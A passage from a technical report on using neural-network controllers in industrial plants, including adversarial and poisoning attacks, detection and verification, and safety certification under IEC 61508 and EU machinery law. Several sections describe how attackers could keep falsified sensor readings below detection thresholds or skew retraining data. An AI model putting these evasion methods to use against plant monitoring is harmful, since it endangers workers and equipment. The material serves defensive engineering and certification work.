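A learned controller may remove that protection. If one network replaces the four loops, it can use every measurement to set every valve, so a false pressure reading may change the feed rates as well as the purge. An attacker can also search for small changes to several readings that together have an unusually large effect on the network. The resulting commands still pass authentication, which checks that they came from the right computer with the right credentials but not that the readings behind them were true.

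A survey of 101 studies, *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), divides attacks on industrial models into evasion, poisoning and extraction. Evasion alters the inputs of a working model, poisoning corrupts its training data, and extraction copies a model by querying it many times. Engineers can watch for these attacks, and for a stolen or altered model file, in several places.

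The earliest place to detect an attack is the controller's input, where software can check whether the readings fall within the conditions that the training data covered and whether related sensors agree. A simple range check won't be enough, because an attacker can keep false readings within the sensors' normal ranges, as Cárdenas and colleagues did with all of theirs.

A detector can compare the learned controller's output with that of a reference controller, such as the old PI loops running in parallel without control of the valves. Suppose the learned controller sets the purge valve to 20 per cent open while the reference calculates 45. A single difference like this may arise because the learned controller has a better way to run the plant, but a lasting difference deserves attention, and the cumulative test can detect that too. The reference needs its own readings, because if both controllers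 receive the same false pressure, they may produce the same dangerous command.

Detectors trained on human operation have difficulty monitoring a controller's outputs when it behaves in new but legitimate ways, such as the valve moves that surprised the operators at ENEOS. One disturbance in Blakely's comparison imitated an operator's small, occasional set-point changes. The best classical detectors flagged every altered record, both on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on the sodium loop, while the neural detectors flagged at most 12 per cent. One of those classical detectors might raise constant alarms about a newly installed controller, while a neural detector might miss an intruder who makes similar changes.

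One remedy is to collect a new baseline while people supervise the learned controller. Blakely trained the detectors on all the plant's operating conditions, because a detector trained on only the most common ones treats the rest as abnormal.

The physical residual is less sensitive to a change of controller because the plant model takes the command as an input and predicts what the process should do next, whether a person, a PI loop or a network chose it. However, a new controller may move the plant into conditions where the model is less accurate. If the tank model is then wrong by 0.8 cm at every step, S grows by 0.3 cm per step and raises a false alarm at the 17th. Engineers could prevent this by raising b to 0.8 cm, but an attacker could then keep the reading wrong by a larger amount indefinitely without raising an alarm.

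Every retraining of the controller can cause this problem again and gives attackers another opportunity. Durand and Leonard (2025), in *Investigating Resilience of Cyberattack Detection Using Lyapunov-Based Economic Model Predictive Control*, warn that when engineers keep updating a process model from recent data, an attacker who skews that data could lead them to build a model that is, in effect, "specified" by the attacker. Their subject is the plant model inside an MPC, but the same argument applies to a learned controller. If engineers update the detector's plant model from the same skewed data, the residual may disappear too.

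The model file and its updates therefore also need protection. The controller's computer can refuse any file without a valid digital signature, which prevents an intruder from simply replacing the network. A signature does not reveal poisoned training data, because the engineers would sign the resulting model. To look for poisoning, they can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of inputs, including dangerous conditions, and investigate every large difference before installing the update. They can also keep one plant model that is never updated automatically.

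### Attacks on fault diagnosers

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) measured how easily small changes to Tennessee Eastman data mislead neural networks that diagnose faults. The networks do not control any valves, so the study does not show how the attacks would affect the plant. A wrong diagnosis could still lead an operator, or a controller that uses it, to take the wrong action.

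The study used simulations of 28 kinds of fault, with 100 runs of each. A network receives 32 consecutive records of 52 variables and either classifies the plant as normal or identifies which fault has occurred. The three networks correctly classified 89 to 91 per cent of unaltered inputs.

The attacks could change each value by up to ε standard deviations. At ε = 0.03, projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack in the collimator study, cut accuracy to between 47 and 49 per cent for all three. Random changes of the same size left it between 75 and 88 per cent. The attacker does not need the network's weights. Changes designed using a substitute network, trained on the diagnoser's inputs and outputs, reduced accuracy almost as much, to between 52 and 54 per cent.

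They also tried several defences. An autoencoder, trained to remove noise, can clean the readings before the diagnoser receives them. Quantisation rounds the readings to a fixed number of levels, so that some small changes disappear. These are the results for a temporal convolutional network, one of the three diagnosers:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy under six attacks, ε = 0.03 | Lowest accuracy under six attacks, ε = 0.30 |
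|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Quantisation | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Adversarial training with quantisation | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Adversarial training gave the most consistent protection, but it more than doubled the share of wrong diagnoses in normal use, from 10 to 23 per cent. The plant would face these extra errors every day, while attacks may be rare. Training against a single attack strength kept accuracy at 0.90, but the network remained vulnerable to changes of other sizes. The researchers propose combining adversarial training with quantisation. This lowers accuracy by only one percentage point when there is no attack, but PGD attacks still defeat it at large ε.

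Defensive distillation shows why engineers should test a defence with more than one attack. It trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first, which masks the gradients. At ε = 0.30, the protected network's accuracy was 0.81 under PGD but only 0.23 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different search method.

The attacks could alter all 52 variables freely in each window, including the controller's own outputs. An intruder who controls three sensors would have far fewer options, and their changes would have to be consistent from one window to the next. As with the naive attack on the collimator network, some of the altered inputs may be physically impossible. The accuracies under attack may therefore be lower than they would be in a real plant.

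### Verifying what the detector lets through

The changes that mislead these networks can be too small for a residual test to detect. In the simplified plant of Cárdenas and colleagues, the pressure had a standard deviation of 14.7 kPa in normal runs, so a change of ε = 0.03 standard deviations is 0.44 kPa. That is about a ninth of the 4.1 kPa that the test subtracts at each reading. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the plant, and the networks' data include faults, which make the standard deviations larger.

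This suggests dividing the work between intrusion detection and robustness verification. The detector limits how far an attacker can falsify the readings without raising an alarm, and the verifier has to show that the controller is safe for all falsified readings within that limit. Cárdenas and colleagues tested three kinds of undetected attack in simulation. Using the detector's limit in a proof is an inference from their work rather than a result they report.

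For the tank, the limit follows from b and the threshold. With a perfect plant model, no single undetected reading can be wrong by more than 5.5 cm. Engineers could therefore verify the controller for all sensor errors up to 5.5 cm. If the plant model may be wrong by 0.3 cm, they have to allow for sensor errors up to 5.8 cm.

A proof that allows the largest error at every step is safe but pessimistic, because the test takes earlier errors into account. Over 100 steps, undetected errors can add up to at most 5 + 100 × 0.5 = 55 cm, whereas 100 errors of 5.5 cm would add up to 550 cm. This difference affects what engineers can prove about the tank controlled by two ReLUs, where each new deviation is half the previous one plus, at worst, half the sensor error. If the error could be 5.5 cm at every step, the level could end up almost 5.5 cm from its set point.

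With the detector included, the worst-case deviation is 3 cm. The attacker first keeps the error at 0.5 cm, which leaves S at zero and moves the level 0.5 cm from the set point. One reading wrong by 5.5 cm then gives a deviation of 0.25 + 2.75 = 3 cm. After that, S is at the threshold and the attacker has to return to small errors. If the tank overflows 4 cm above the set point, only the proof that includes the detector can show that the tank is safe.

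Such a proof treats S as another state variable, like the level. The cumulative test consists of additions, a maximum with zero and an absolute value, |r| = ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r), so tools that verify ReLU networks in a control loop could include the detector in the same formula. Such an analysis would be less pessimistic than analyses of uncertain measurements that let the error take its worst value at every moment.

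The proof covers only attacks on the readings. If an intruder replaces the network, the proof no longer applies to the controller in use, so the integrity checks on the model file remain necessary. Engineers also have to verify the loop again whenever they retrain the controller, raise b or raise the threshold. The limit on the error holds only until the alarm sounds, because the attacker then has no reason to hide and can send any reading. The plant must stay safe from then until a person or an automatic system responds.

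### Responding to an alarm

Cárdenas and colleagues tested an automatic response that, when the alarm sounds, sends the controller the plant model's estimate in place of the suspicious reading. Without it, the attack that halved the pressure reading would have raised the true pressure to 3,000 kPa after about 13 hours. The detector switched to the estimate after 42 minutes and kept the plant safe.

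A false alarm also causes the switch, so the response must be safe when nothing is wrong. To provoke false alarms, the researchers lowered every threshold to a tenth of its original value. In 1,000 runs they got 220 alarms, about one per week of operation, and the pressure never exceeded 2,794 kPa. They regard the estimate as a temporary measure until a person investigates, and consider a delay of a couple of hours acceptable for this plant. A fast process would leave much less time.

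Switching from the learned controller to a simpler fallback helps if someone has tampered with the neural network. It does not help much against a false sensor, because the fallback would receive the same reading. In the simplified plant, ordinary PI loops closed the purge valve in response to a false reading. Replacing the sensor's reading with an estimate can help in that case, but a corrupted network may send harmful commands even when all its inputs are correct. Operators therefore need some idea of the cause before they choose a response, unless they can switch both the controller and its readings.

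Ruzbahani used a revised version of the full Tennessee Eastman simulation to study whether operators should investigate first or act immediately. In one example, a group of readings has stopped changing. The network link may have failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or the module that digitises the readings may have frozen, which takes about an hour to replace. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which fault occurred.

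Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the link is the cause. Repairing it first takes 64 minutes on average, because in 40 per cent of cases the operators then have to replace the module as well. Tracing first takes 50 minutes on average. In this simple calculation, tracing first saves time on average whenever the module has more than a 5 per cent chance of being the cause.

In practice, the plant may be close to a shutdown, or the operators may have a backup channel that restores the readings whatever the cause. Ruzbahani simulated 1,990 faults and disturbances and compared the available actions at 9,908 decision points. When the calculation accounted for the operators' uncertainty between these two causes, gathering evidence was the best choice in 15.5 per cent of the ambiguous decisions. In a set with more high-stakes cases, it was best in 33.1 per cent of those without a backup channel.

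When the simulation used the true cause from the start, investigation was the best choice in only 1.1 to 1.3 per cent of decisions, because the correct repair was already known. An AI system trained on such data could learn that investigation is almost never useful. In the high-stakes cases without a backup channel, regret (how much worse the chosen action was than the best available one) was 27 per cent lower for a decision rule trained with the uncertainty included.

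All the incidents were faults, and Ruzbahani warns that an attacker who forges or suppresses evidence would break the method's assumptions. *Safety Graph* (2026) examines how safety responses can also create new openings for attack, using a test bench that connects a PLC, an operator screen and a firewall to the Tennessee Eastman simulation. For example, an intruder might tamper with a backup sensor, then disturb the main one so that the plant switches to the backup.

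Another option is to replace only the commands that would be unsafe. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) combines an attack detector with a shield, a separate component that takes over when the learned controller would enter an unsafe state. The paper, which includes a simulated robot, stresses that the shield must also work against attacks the detector was not trained on.

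Shutting down the plant requires the least knowledge of the cause, provided the safety instrumented system has its own working sensors. It also stops production, which may be what the attacker wants. In the full Tennessee Eastman simulation, the shutdown limits act on the true pressure and level, so false readings cannot prevent a shutdown, although they might in a real plant.

A hand-written fallback controller can contain dangerous mistakes too. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) presents a tool that searches ordinary control code for sequences of decisions that could cause physical harm. A program with three branches can take about 3.5 billion paths over 20 cycles, too many to simulate one by one. RampoNN calculates which commands each branch can produce and groups similar paths. It then uses a neural-network model of the plant to bound how close each group can come to breaking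 a safety rule.

RampoNN discards the groups that it can prove safe and searches the others for an actual violation. Its networks use adjustable polynomials instead of ReLUs, which gives tighter bounds over many steps. In tests on a PLC-controlled water tank and a car engine, RampoNN cut the search time by up to 98.27 per cent. The guarantee depends on knowing how far the neural-network model can differ from the real plant. For a fallback controller, the search should include the states in which the controller might have to take over, since these may be far from normal operation.

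German research projects have tried to automate more of the response. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project HAIP* describes one that ran from 2020 to 2023 and aimed to combine process and network detectors, explain their results to operators, recommend actions and start some defences automatically.

When a person or object crosses a light barrier around a machine tool, the machine stops, and someone normally has to confirm that the danger zone is clear before it restarts. The goal of the KIbSIS project, which runs from October 2025 to April 2028, is for an AI system to give this confirmation instead, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Paving the way for self-organizing factories*. Siemens leads the project with Fraunhofer AISEC, the machine-tool maker TRUMPF and the security company Wibu-Systems. A partner in South Korea is helping to build a demonstrator planned for 2028.

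If the KIbSIS model wrongly reports that someone is in the zone, the factory loses production time, but if it wrongly reports that the zone is clear, the machine may start with a person inside. An attacker who can alter the model's inputs could therefore undo a safety stop without touching the light barrier. The partners also plan to develop anomaly detection, a hardened computer platform, tamper-resistant chips for cryptographic keys, and a reliable list of all the software components in each product.

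## What functional-safety certification asks of a learned component

The partners in the KIbSIS project want a model to confirm that nobody is inside a machine's danger zone. People's safety would depend on the model's answer, so an assessor would want the same kind of evidence for it as for a light barrier or an emergency valve. The main standard for such evidence is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry.

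In *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) calls IEC 61508 the manufacturer's standard because companies use it to develop and certify devices. Plant owners and engineering firms follow IEC 61511, the process industry's version, when they combine such devices into a safety instrumented system and operate it. Machine builders can also choose ISO 13849, which grades safety functions by performance level instead of SIL.

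### From a hazard to a required SIL

The procedure starts with the plant as it would be without protection. For the cooled reactor that should stay at 80 °C, a HAZOP team might find that a loss of cooling could burst the vessel. The team then defines a safety function, for example closing the feed valve within ten seconds when the temperature reaches 95 °C. The function includes the sensor, the logic and the valve. A SIL always applies to such a function, not to a whole plant or computer.

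The required SIL depends on how often the plant will need the function and how often the company can tolerate the accident. If the function fails on a fraction PFD of the occasions when the plant needs it (PFD stands for probability of failure on demand), then

accident rate = demand rate × PFD

Suppose cooling fails once every two years, and the company will tolerate one burst vessel in 1,000 years. The PFD must then be at most 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which is in the range for SIL 2.

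| SIL | Probability of failure on demand, if demands come less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These limits apply to the whole function, so a learned component can use only part of the allowance. CERN's collimator network mislabelled 6 per cent of its test windows without any attack. If a network missed 6 per cent of dangerous events and worked with a sensor that fails on 2 per cent of demands and a valve that fails on 3 per cent, the whole function would fail on about 11 per cent of demands, which is too high even for SIL 1.

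### Random and systematic failures

A random failure happens when a part wears out or breaks. Engineers can estimate its rate from the records of similar parts and reduce the risk by installing a spare. If two sensors each fail independently on 1 per cent of demands, both fail on only 0.01 per cent.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing or operating procedures, such as a wrong limit in a program. It recurs under the same conditions until someone corrects the cause. Installing a second copy of the program does not help, because both copies contain the same error.

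Trained networks fail in this second way. A network with fixed weights that misses a certain pattern of readings will miss it every time, and so will any copy of it. Two different networks may do better, but they will probably miss some of the same patterns if they share training data.

Developers cannot look up the rate of systematic failures in a table of component data, so IEC 61508 sets rules for how they must work, which get stricter as the SIL rises. Developers specify what the software must do, divide it into modules, and test each module and each combination against its specification. They also restrict the programming language. Lundteigen gives the example of ABB's safety controllers, whose manual forbids loops in safety programs written as structured text. The loops in CERN's cooling-tower program would break this rule. Engineers could avoid them by writing out the network's 248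 multiplications one by one, but the collimator network is far too large for this.

After installation, owners must record failures, recalculate the PFD and test more often if it is too high. They must also review every modification. Even a new set point can require them to return to the hazard analysis, and retraining a network may change all its weights at once.

### What four years without failure can prove

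Operating experience could in principle replace some of this evidence, and the learned controller at Yokkaichi has run for about four years, or 35,000 hours. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean record is the one for which this probability is 5 per cent:

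λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

For 35,000 hours (four years) without a dangerous failure, the limit is about 8.6 failures per 100,000 hours, or one every 16 months. A controller with that rate of dangerous failure would still have a 5% chance of running for four years without one.

SIL 1 in continuous operation requires a dangerous failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours. For operating history alone to show this, the controller would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. One such failure would raise the total to about 474,000 hours. SIL 3 requires a hundred times as much operating time as SIL 1, or about 3,400 years with no dangerous failures.

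ENEOS claims no SIL for its controller, and it does not need one if independent equipment provides the protection. The controller's failure rate still matters, because its mistakes can create demands on that equipment. Under IEC 61511, engineers must assume that a control system not built to the standard fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours. At that rate, a company that tolerates one accident in 1,000 years needs a safety function with a PFD of about 0.011, which is SIL 1. If the engineers' only evidence were four years of operation without a dangerous failure, and they used the upper limit of 8.6 failures in 100,000 hours, they would have to plan for 0.75 demands a year and a PFD of about 0.0013, which is SIL 2. The true rate may be far below that limit, but weak evidence about a model can still make the conventional protection more expensive.

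A hundred identical columns could collect 300,000 hours in about four months. But they would all have to run the same version of the model under the conditions in which it will later be used, because a model's failure rate depends on its inputs. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a talk by an assessor at the certification company exida, gives a formula for this:

λ = sum over all conditions x of λ(x)·p(x)

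Here λ(x) is the failure rate under condition x, and p(x) is the share of time the model spends under that condition. Suppose a controller fails once in a million hours of steady running but once in 2,000 hours of start-up. If start-ups take 1 per cent of the time, the overall rate is about 6 failures in a million hours, which is within SIL 1. If more frequent start-ups raise that share to 3 per cent, the rate rises to 16 in a million hours, and the same model no longer meets SIL 1. To confirm the start-up failure rate, engineers would need 6,000 hours of start-ups without a failure, which would take almost 70 years to collect at a single plant that spends 1 per cent of its time on start-ups.

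Functions that act only on demand are easier to test, because engineers can create the demands themselves. Twenty-nine successes in a row support a PFD below 0.1, and 299 support one below 0.01, by the same formula as for random noise on the collimator signals. The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) includes statistical tests on independent data and risk-dependent minimum requirements in its framework for assessing AI. The test events must resemble real ones and be independent of each other, so 300 recordings of the same two fires would not count as 300 demands.

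### AI in the current edition of IEC 61508

Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition, which is now in force, "does not permit" the use of AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post, gives a milder reading of Part 3, which covers software. It says the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1, and that AI is "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

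The milder reading is closer to the text. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults, and "not recommended" means that developers who use the technique anyway should justify it and get the assessor's agreement. Analog Devices also cites a passage in Part 7 suggesting that AI could efficiently support supervision in a separate channel of a safety system.

In practice, a developer would find the justification hard to write. Part 3 lists properties that safety software should have, and Lundteigen explains why four of them are difficult for a trained model:

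- The specification should be correct, but much of a trained model's specification exists only as training data.
- The design should be free of faults, but reviewers cannot read a network's weights as they would read code.
- The software should be simple enough for engineers to understand and verify completely.
- Its behaviour should be predictable, but a model may respond unexpectedly where its training data were thin, or when conditions change over the years.

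Formal verification helps most with the last of these. At the cooling towers, it also revealed that the network broke its fan-speed rule, a fault that code review was unlikely to find. But verification can only check properties that somebody has written down, so it does not solve the problem of the missing specification.

### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, tries to identify which uses of AI an assessor could accept. It describes AI technology by class and usage level. Because it is a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements for a product to meet.

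The class depends on how well developers can show that the technology has the necessary properties. For Class I, the existing functional-safety standards are enough. For Class II, they are not, but developers can find additional methods to fill the gap. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. A small network with fixed weights, like CERN's, could plausibly fall into Class II. A controller that keeps learning in service would be much harder to place there. ISO/IEC warns that continuous learning undermines earlier verification as the behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

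The usage level depends on the model's job:

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network that detects a flame and triggers a shutdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model that reports wear in a safety sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that drafts shutdown logic |
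| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that drafts a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller whose errors trigger the safety system |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An energy forecast on a separate computer |

The Yokkaichi controller most likely belongs to Level C. It would move to Level A1 if an interlock relied on the model's estimate of the liquid level.

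### The standards still in preparation

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part specification, is intended to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1, the requirements, as a project that began at DIN in February 2025. Part 3 will contain examples, and according to ISO/IEC the vote on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early stage, and more drafting will follow.

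The next edition of IEC 61508 is much closer to publication. IEC (2026) lists the final vote on Part 1 as closed on 13 November, and the vote on Part 3 closed the same day. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. In the 2025 draft of Part 1, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard applies on its own to Class I software and in combination with TS 22440 to Class II software. The draft does not extend the standard to Class III software, although developers may still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. The final wording may differ.

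If it stays the same, a manufacturer with a Class II network will need both documents, not just a new edition of IEC 61508. A less conspicuous change to Part 3 may matter just as much for retrained models. IEC (2026) mentions new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a modification to check that nothing has become worse.

Plant owners will have to wait longer. IEC (2026) was still selling the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, with its 2017 amendment, in February.

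ISO and IEC cover robustness in a separate series, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 (2021) surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to assess it. They have also been working on a third part about statistical methods. Fink and colleagues describe a workflow based on this series, TR 5469 and the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800. A safety engineer first states a requirement, such as "the reactor must not overheat". A control engineer makes it measurable, for instance by requiring the temperature to stay below 95 °C when the cooling water is up to 5 °C too warm. A formal methods specialist then translates it into a formula for the verifier. The three usually have to repeat the process several times before the formula expresses what the safety engineer meant.

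A robustness result does not translate directly into a safety integrity level (SIL). Suppose a verifier proves that a network's decision is stable around each of 1,000 recorded inputs. The SIL table requires a probability of failure, but the proof does not show how likely the plant's next reading is to be close to one of those inputs.

### Evidence about the model itself

A company seeking approval can try to prove enough about the model to certify it, or it can put conventional equipment around the model and certify that equipment instead. The European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace explored the first approach in *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (2023). Their example was a convolutional network that estimates an aircraft bearing's remaining useful life using indicators computed from its vibrations. If the estimate is too high, mechanics may leave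 a failing bearing in place.

The researchers expressed requirements on the network as properties for a verifier. One kind was local robustness to errors in the vibration data. Another was monotonicity. If x and x′ are two sets of damage indicators, and x′ is at least as high as x in each indicator, the estimated life f must satisfy

f(x′) ≤ f(x)

This matches engineers' understanding that more damage to a bearing should never mean a longer life. It also covers combinations of readings that nobody has recorded.

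But a network that always answers "500 hours" would pass both checks. The proofs rule out some kinds of absurd behaviour, but only comparisons with real bearings can show that the estimates are accurate. A safety case therefore needs both the proofs and the comparisons, along with evidence about the training data and the computer that runs the network. The study was research into what such evidence could look like, and did not lead to a certificate for the estimator.

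### A conventional layer around the model

A runtime safety envelope lets the model act freely as long as a simpler component can still prevent an accident. Take a tank that overflows at 4 metres. The inlet can raise the level by at most r = 0.2 metres a minute, an independent valve needs T = 3 minutes to shut off the flow, and the level sensor may be wrong by e = 0.1 metres. The envelope must take over when the measured level h reaches

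h = 4 − e − r·T = 3.3 metres

No command from the model can make the tank overflow as long as these figures are right and the sensor and valve work. An assessor can therefore examine the sensor, a one-line comparison and the valve with the methods of IEC 61508, and largely ignore the model. If someone later installs a pump that fills the tank twice as fast, the limit must fall to 2.7 metres, and the old envelope is unsafe even though all its parts still work.

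The envelope means that the model can never use the top 0.7 metres of the tank. It also interrupts some runs that would have ended safely, for example when the model was about to close the inlet at 3.4 metres.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, measured this trade-off for Hitachi on a simulated robot arm. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* explains that the arm was trained by reinforcement learning to carry a workpiece to a target while a person entered its workspace in various ways. The researchers went through a list of known AI risks, selected countermeasures for those that applied, and combined them into an envelope that checks, monitors and protects the learned planner. TR 5469 describes architectures of this kind.

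They then ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how many the arm completed safely and how many it completed successfully. Each countermeasure made the arm safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The arm also completed fewer tasks, since the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have been safe without it. Fraunhofer IKS calls the loss of productivity acceptable but gives no percentages, so a factory owner cannot estimate the lost production.

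Even if the arm had completed all 10,000 scenarios safely, the upper limit on unsafe outcomes would be 0.03 per cent per scenario. If a person entered the workspace once an hour, that limit would be 30 times the rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 allows. To demonstrate SIL 1, the researchers would need 300,000 scenarios without a failure and a simulator that represented real people accurately. Engineers can avoid most of this testing with a simple envelope like the one for the tank, because they can calculate the limit.

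Envelopes work best where a simple measurement reveals the danger and a safe state is easy to reach. In the KIbSIS example, the model itself has to detect the person. A conventional layer that could reliably check the model's answer could also replace the model. Developers of such perception systems therefore have to produce evidence about the model.

### A certified detector with a neural network inside

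At least one product that relies on a neural network for its safety decision already has an IEC 61508 certificate. It is the FL4000H, an infrared flame detector for places such as oil and gas plants. According to MSA Safety's *FL4000 Brochure* (2024), the detector digitises and processes the signals from four infrared sensors, then passes them to a neural network for classification. Further processing sets the alarm relays and other outputs. Process Worldwide's *Flame Detection for the Oil Industry* describes the network as a mathematical model that links certain patterns of infrared radiation to flames.

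MSA Safety advertises the FL4000H flame detector as "SIL 3 Suitable", which means that engineers may use it in a SIL 3 function if the function as a whole meets SIL 3 requirements. FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* covers the complete device and its safety manual. FM Approvals therefore certified the device that contains the neural network, not the network alone or a protective layer around it.

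This may not conflict with the advice against AI from SIL 2 upwards, because that advice concerns AI that corrects faults. A network with fixed weights that only classifies four signals is also easier to assess than most learned models, and engineers can test it thoroughly by lighting fires in front of it.

A detector's SIL rating mainly reflects how it was developed and how often its electronics fail without anyone noticing. An electronics failure rate of 0.05 per cent of demands, for example, is low enough for SIL 3, even if the network misses 2 per cent of fires seen through thick smoke. Buyers therefore also need evidence of detection performance. For the FL4000H, this includes certification to EN 54-10, the European standard for flame detectors, which involves test fires.

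Other recent certificates that mention AI cover management processes or engineering tools. TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification to ISO/PAS 8800 in August, for the management processes at a development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. This certification does not approve any particular model. Computer & Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* reports on a development environment with AI support that its maker, Neuron Automation, says is certified for applications up to SIL 3. That certificate covers a tool that helps engineers write safety programs, and the finished program need not contain any AI.

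### What assessors still lack

O'Brien lists seven standard software checks that do not carry over directly to neural networks, including testing individual modules, tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and measuring code coverage. Assessors want tests to run every line of a program because an untested line could do something unexpected. But a network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test of the cooling-tower network would execute almost every line. Assessors would learn almost nothing from this coverage of nearly 100 per cent, because the test would exercise only one of the network's many combinations of active and inactive units.

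With a trained model, an assessor has to examine the data instead. O'Brien wants evidence that there were enough training data, that they covered all the conditions the model will meet, and that the model is used only in those conditions. exida advises identifying the factors that most affect the model's behaviour and checking their range in the data. For a distillation column, these might be the feed composition, the feed rate and the outdoor temperature. Operators can then monitor the same factors.

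Developers and assessors still have no agreed way to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. O'Brien makes this point about ISO/PAS 8800, which leaves companies free to choose their methods. This freedom encourages new techniques, but two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In a conference abstract, exida concedes that bringing AI into safety systems will take longer than people first expected, and that the crucial methods may not have been discovered yet.

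Safety engineers once had a similar debate about software. Lundteigen recalls that when PLCs arrived in the 1980s, many specialists wanted to keep their hardwired relays because software was harder to understand, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. They eventually accepted software after developing ways to specify, write and test it. Those methods depend on breaking a program into parts and checking each one, which engineers cannot do with a trained network.

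In a mailing-list message titled *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who used AI for safety today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. He adds that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented an accident. He is also concerned about uses below SIL 1, where some people would prefer light regulation. Developers there may put data into a system and celebrate when it behaves well, but Kindermann would still want them to manage requirements, track versions and prove that the concept works.

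## Law and security guidance for AI in machinery and plants

Functional-safety standards describe what an assessor looks for, but in Europe the law determines whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor. Suppose a manufacturer builds a guard for a metal press from a camera and a neural network. It trains the network on images of hands, gloves, tools and sheet metal, and the guard stops the press when the network detects a hand in the opening. The manufacturer freezes the weights before sale, so the network does not keep learning in the factory, and plans to sell the guard in the European Union from February 2027.

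### Who has to assess the guard

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers of most machinery can check for themselves that it meets the legal requirements. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts.

Third-party assessment is compulsory for the six categories in Part A, according to a European Parliament summary. Two concern machine learning. One covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and the other covers machinery with such systems built in. A guard sold separately could fall into the first category. If a press manufacturer develops its own guard and builds it in, the second could apply, but the assessor would examine only the guard.

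Part B includes devices that detect people, so the guard is on the list even if it is not self-evolving. Cegate, a compliance website, explains that manufacturers in most of the listed categories can still assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards in full. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has recognised, and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The IEC has specifications for camera-based guards that use reference patterns or stereo vision, but these do not cover trained networks. The maker of the press guard will therefore probably need an outside assessor under either part.

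### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that sells AI assurance services, argues that the term includes models that stopped learning before sale, even frozen reinforcement-learning controllers. In its view, the risk comes from unpredictable behaviour that training produces and that remains after training ends.

The recitals, which explain the purpose of a law, give some support to both sides. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains the version that Parliament adopted in April 2023. One recital justifies outside assessment of self-evolving systems on the grounds of their data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network also depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that is still learning.

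The next recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to perform certain automated functions. The frozen guard can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its decision rule in the usual sense, so it meets only the first condition. Elsewhere, the regulation refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour during its life, which suggests that the drafters mainly had in mind products that change after sale. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" better, but a manufacturer who relies on it risks a dispute with the authorities.

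The answer matters more for a frozen network that monitors the sound of a bearing and stops the machine before the bearing breaks than for the press guard, which is in Part B anyway. If no other category covers this network, its maker needs an outside assessor under Intertek's reading but not under the narrow reading.

The dispute may become less important as standards improve. Under the regulation, a category with a serious risk belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are missing or the methods for assessing the risk are uncertain. The Commission can move a category to Part B when these reasons no longer apply.

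### What the guard must withstand

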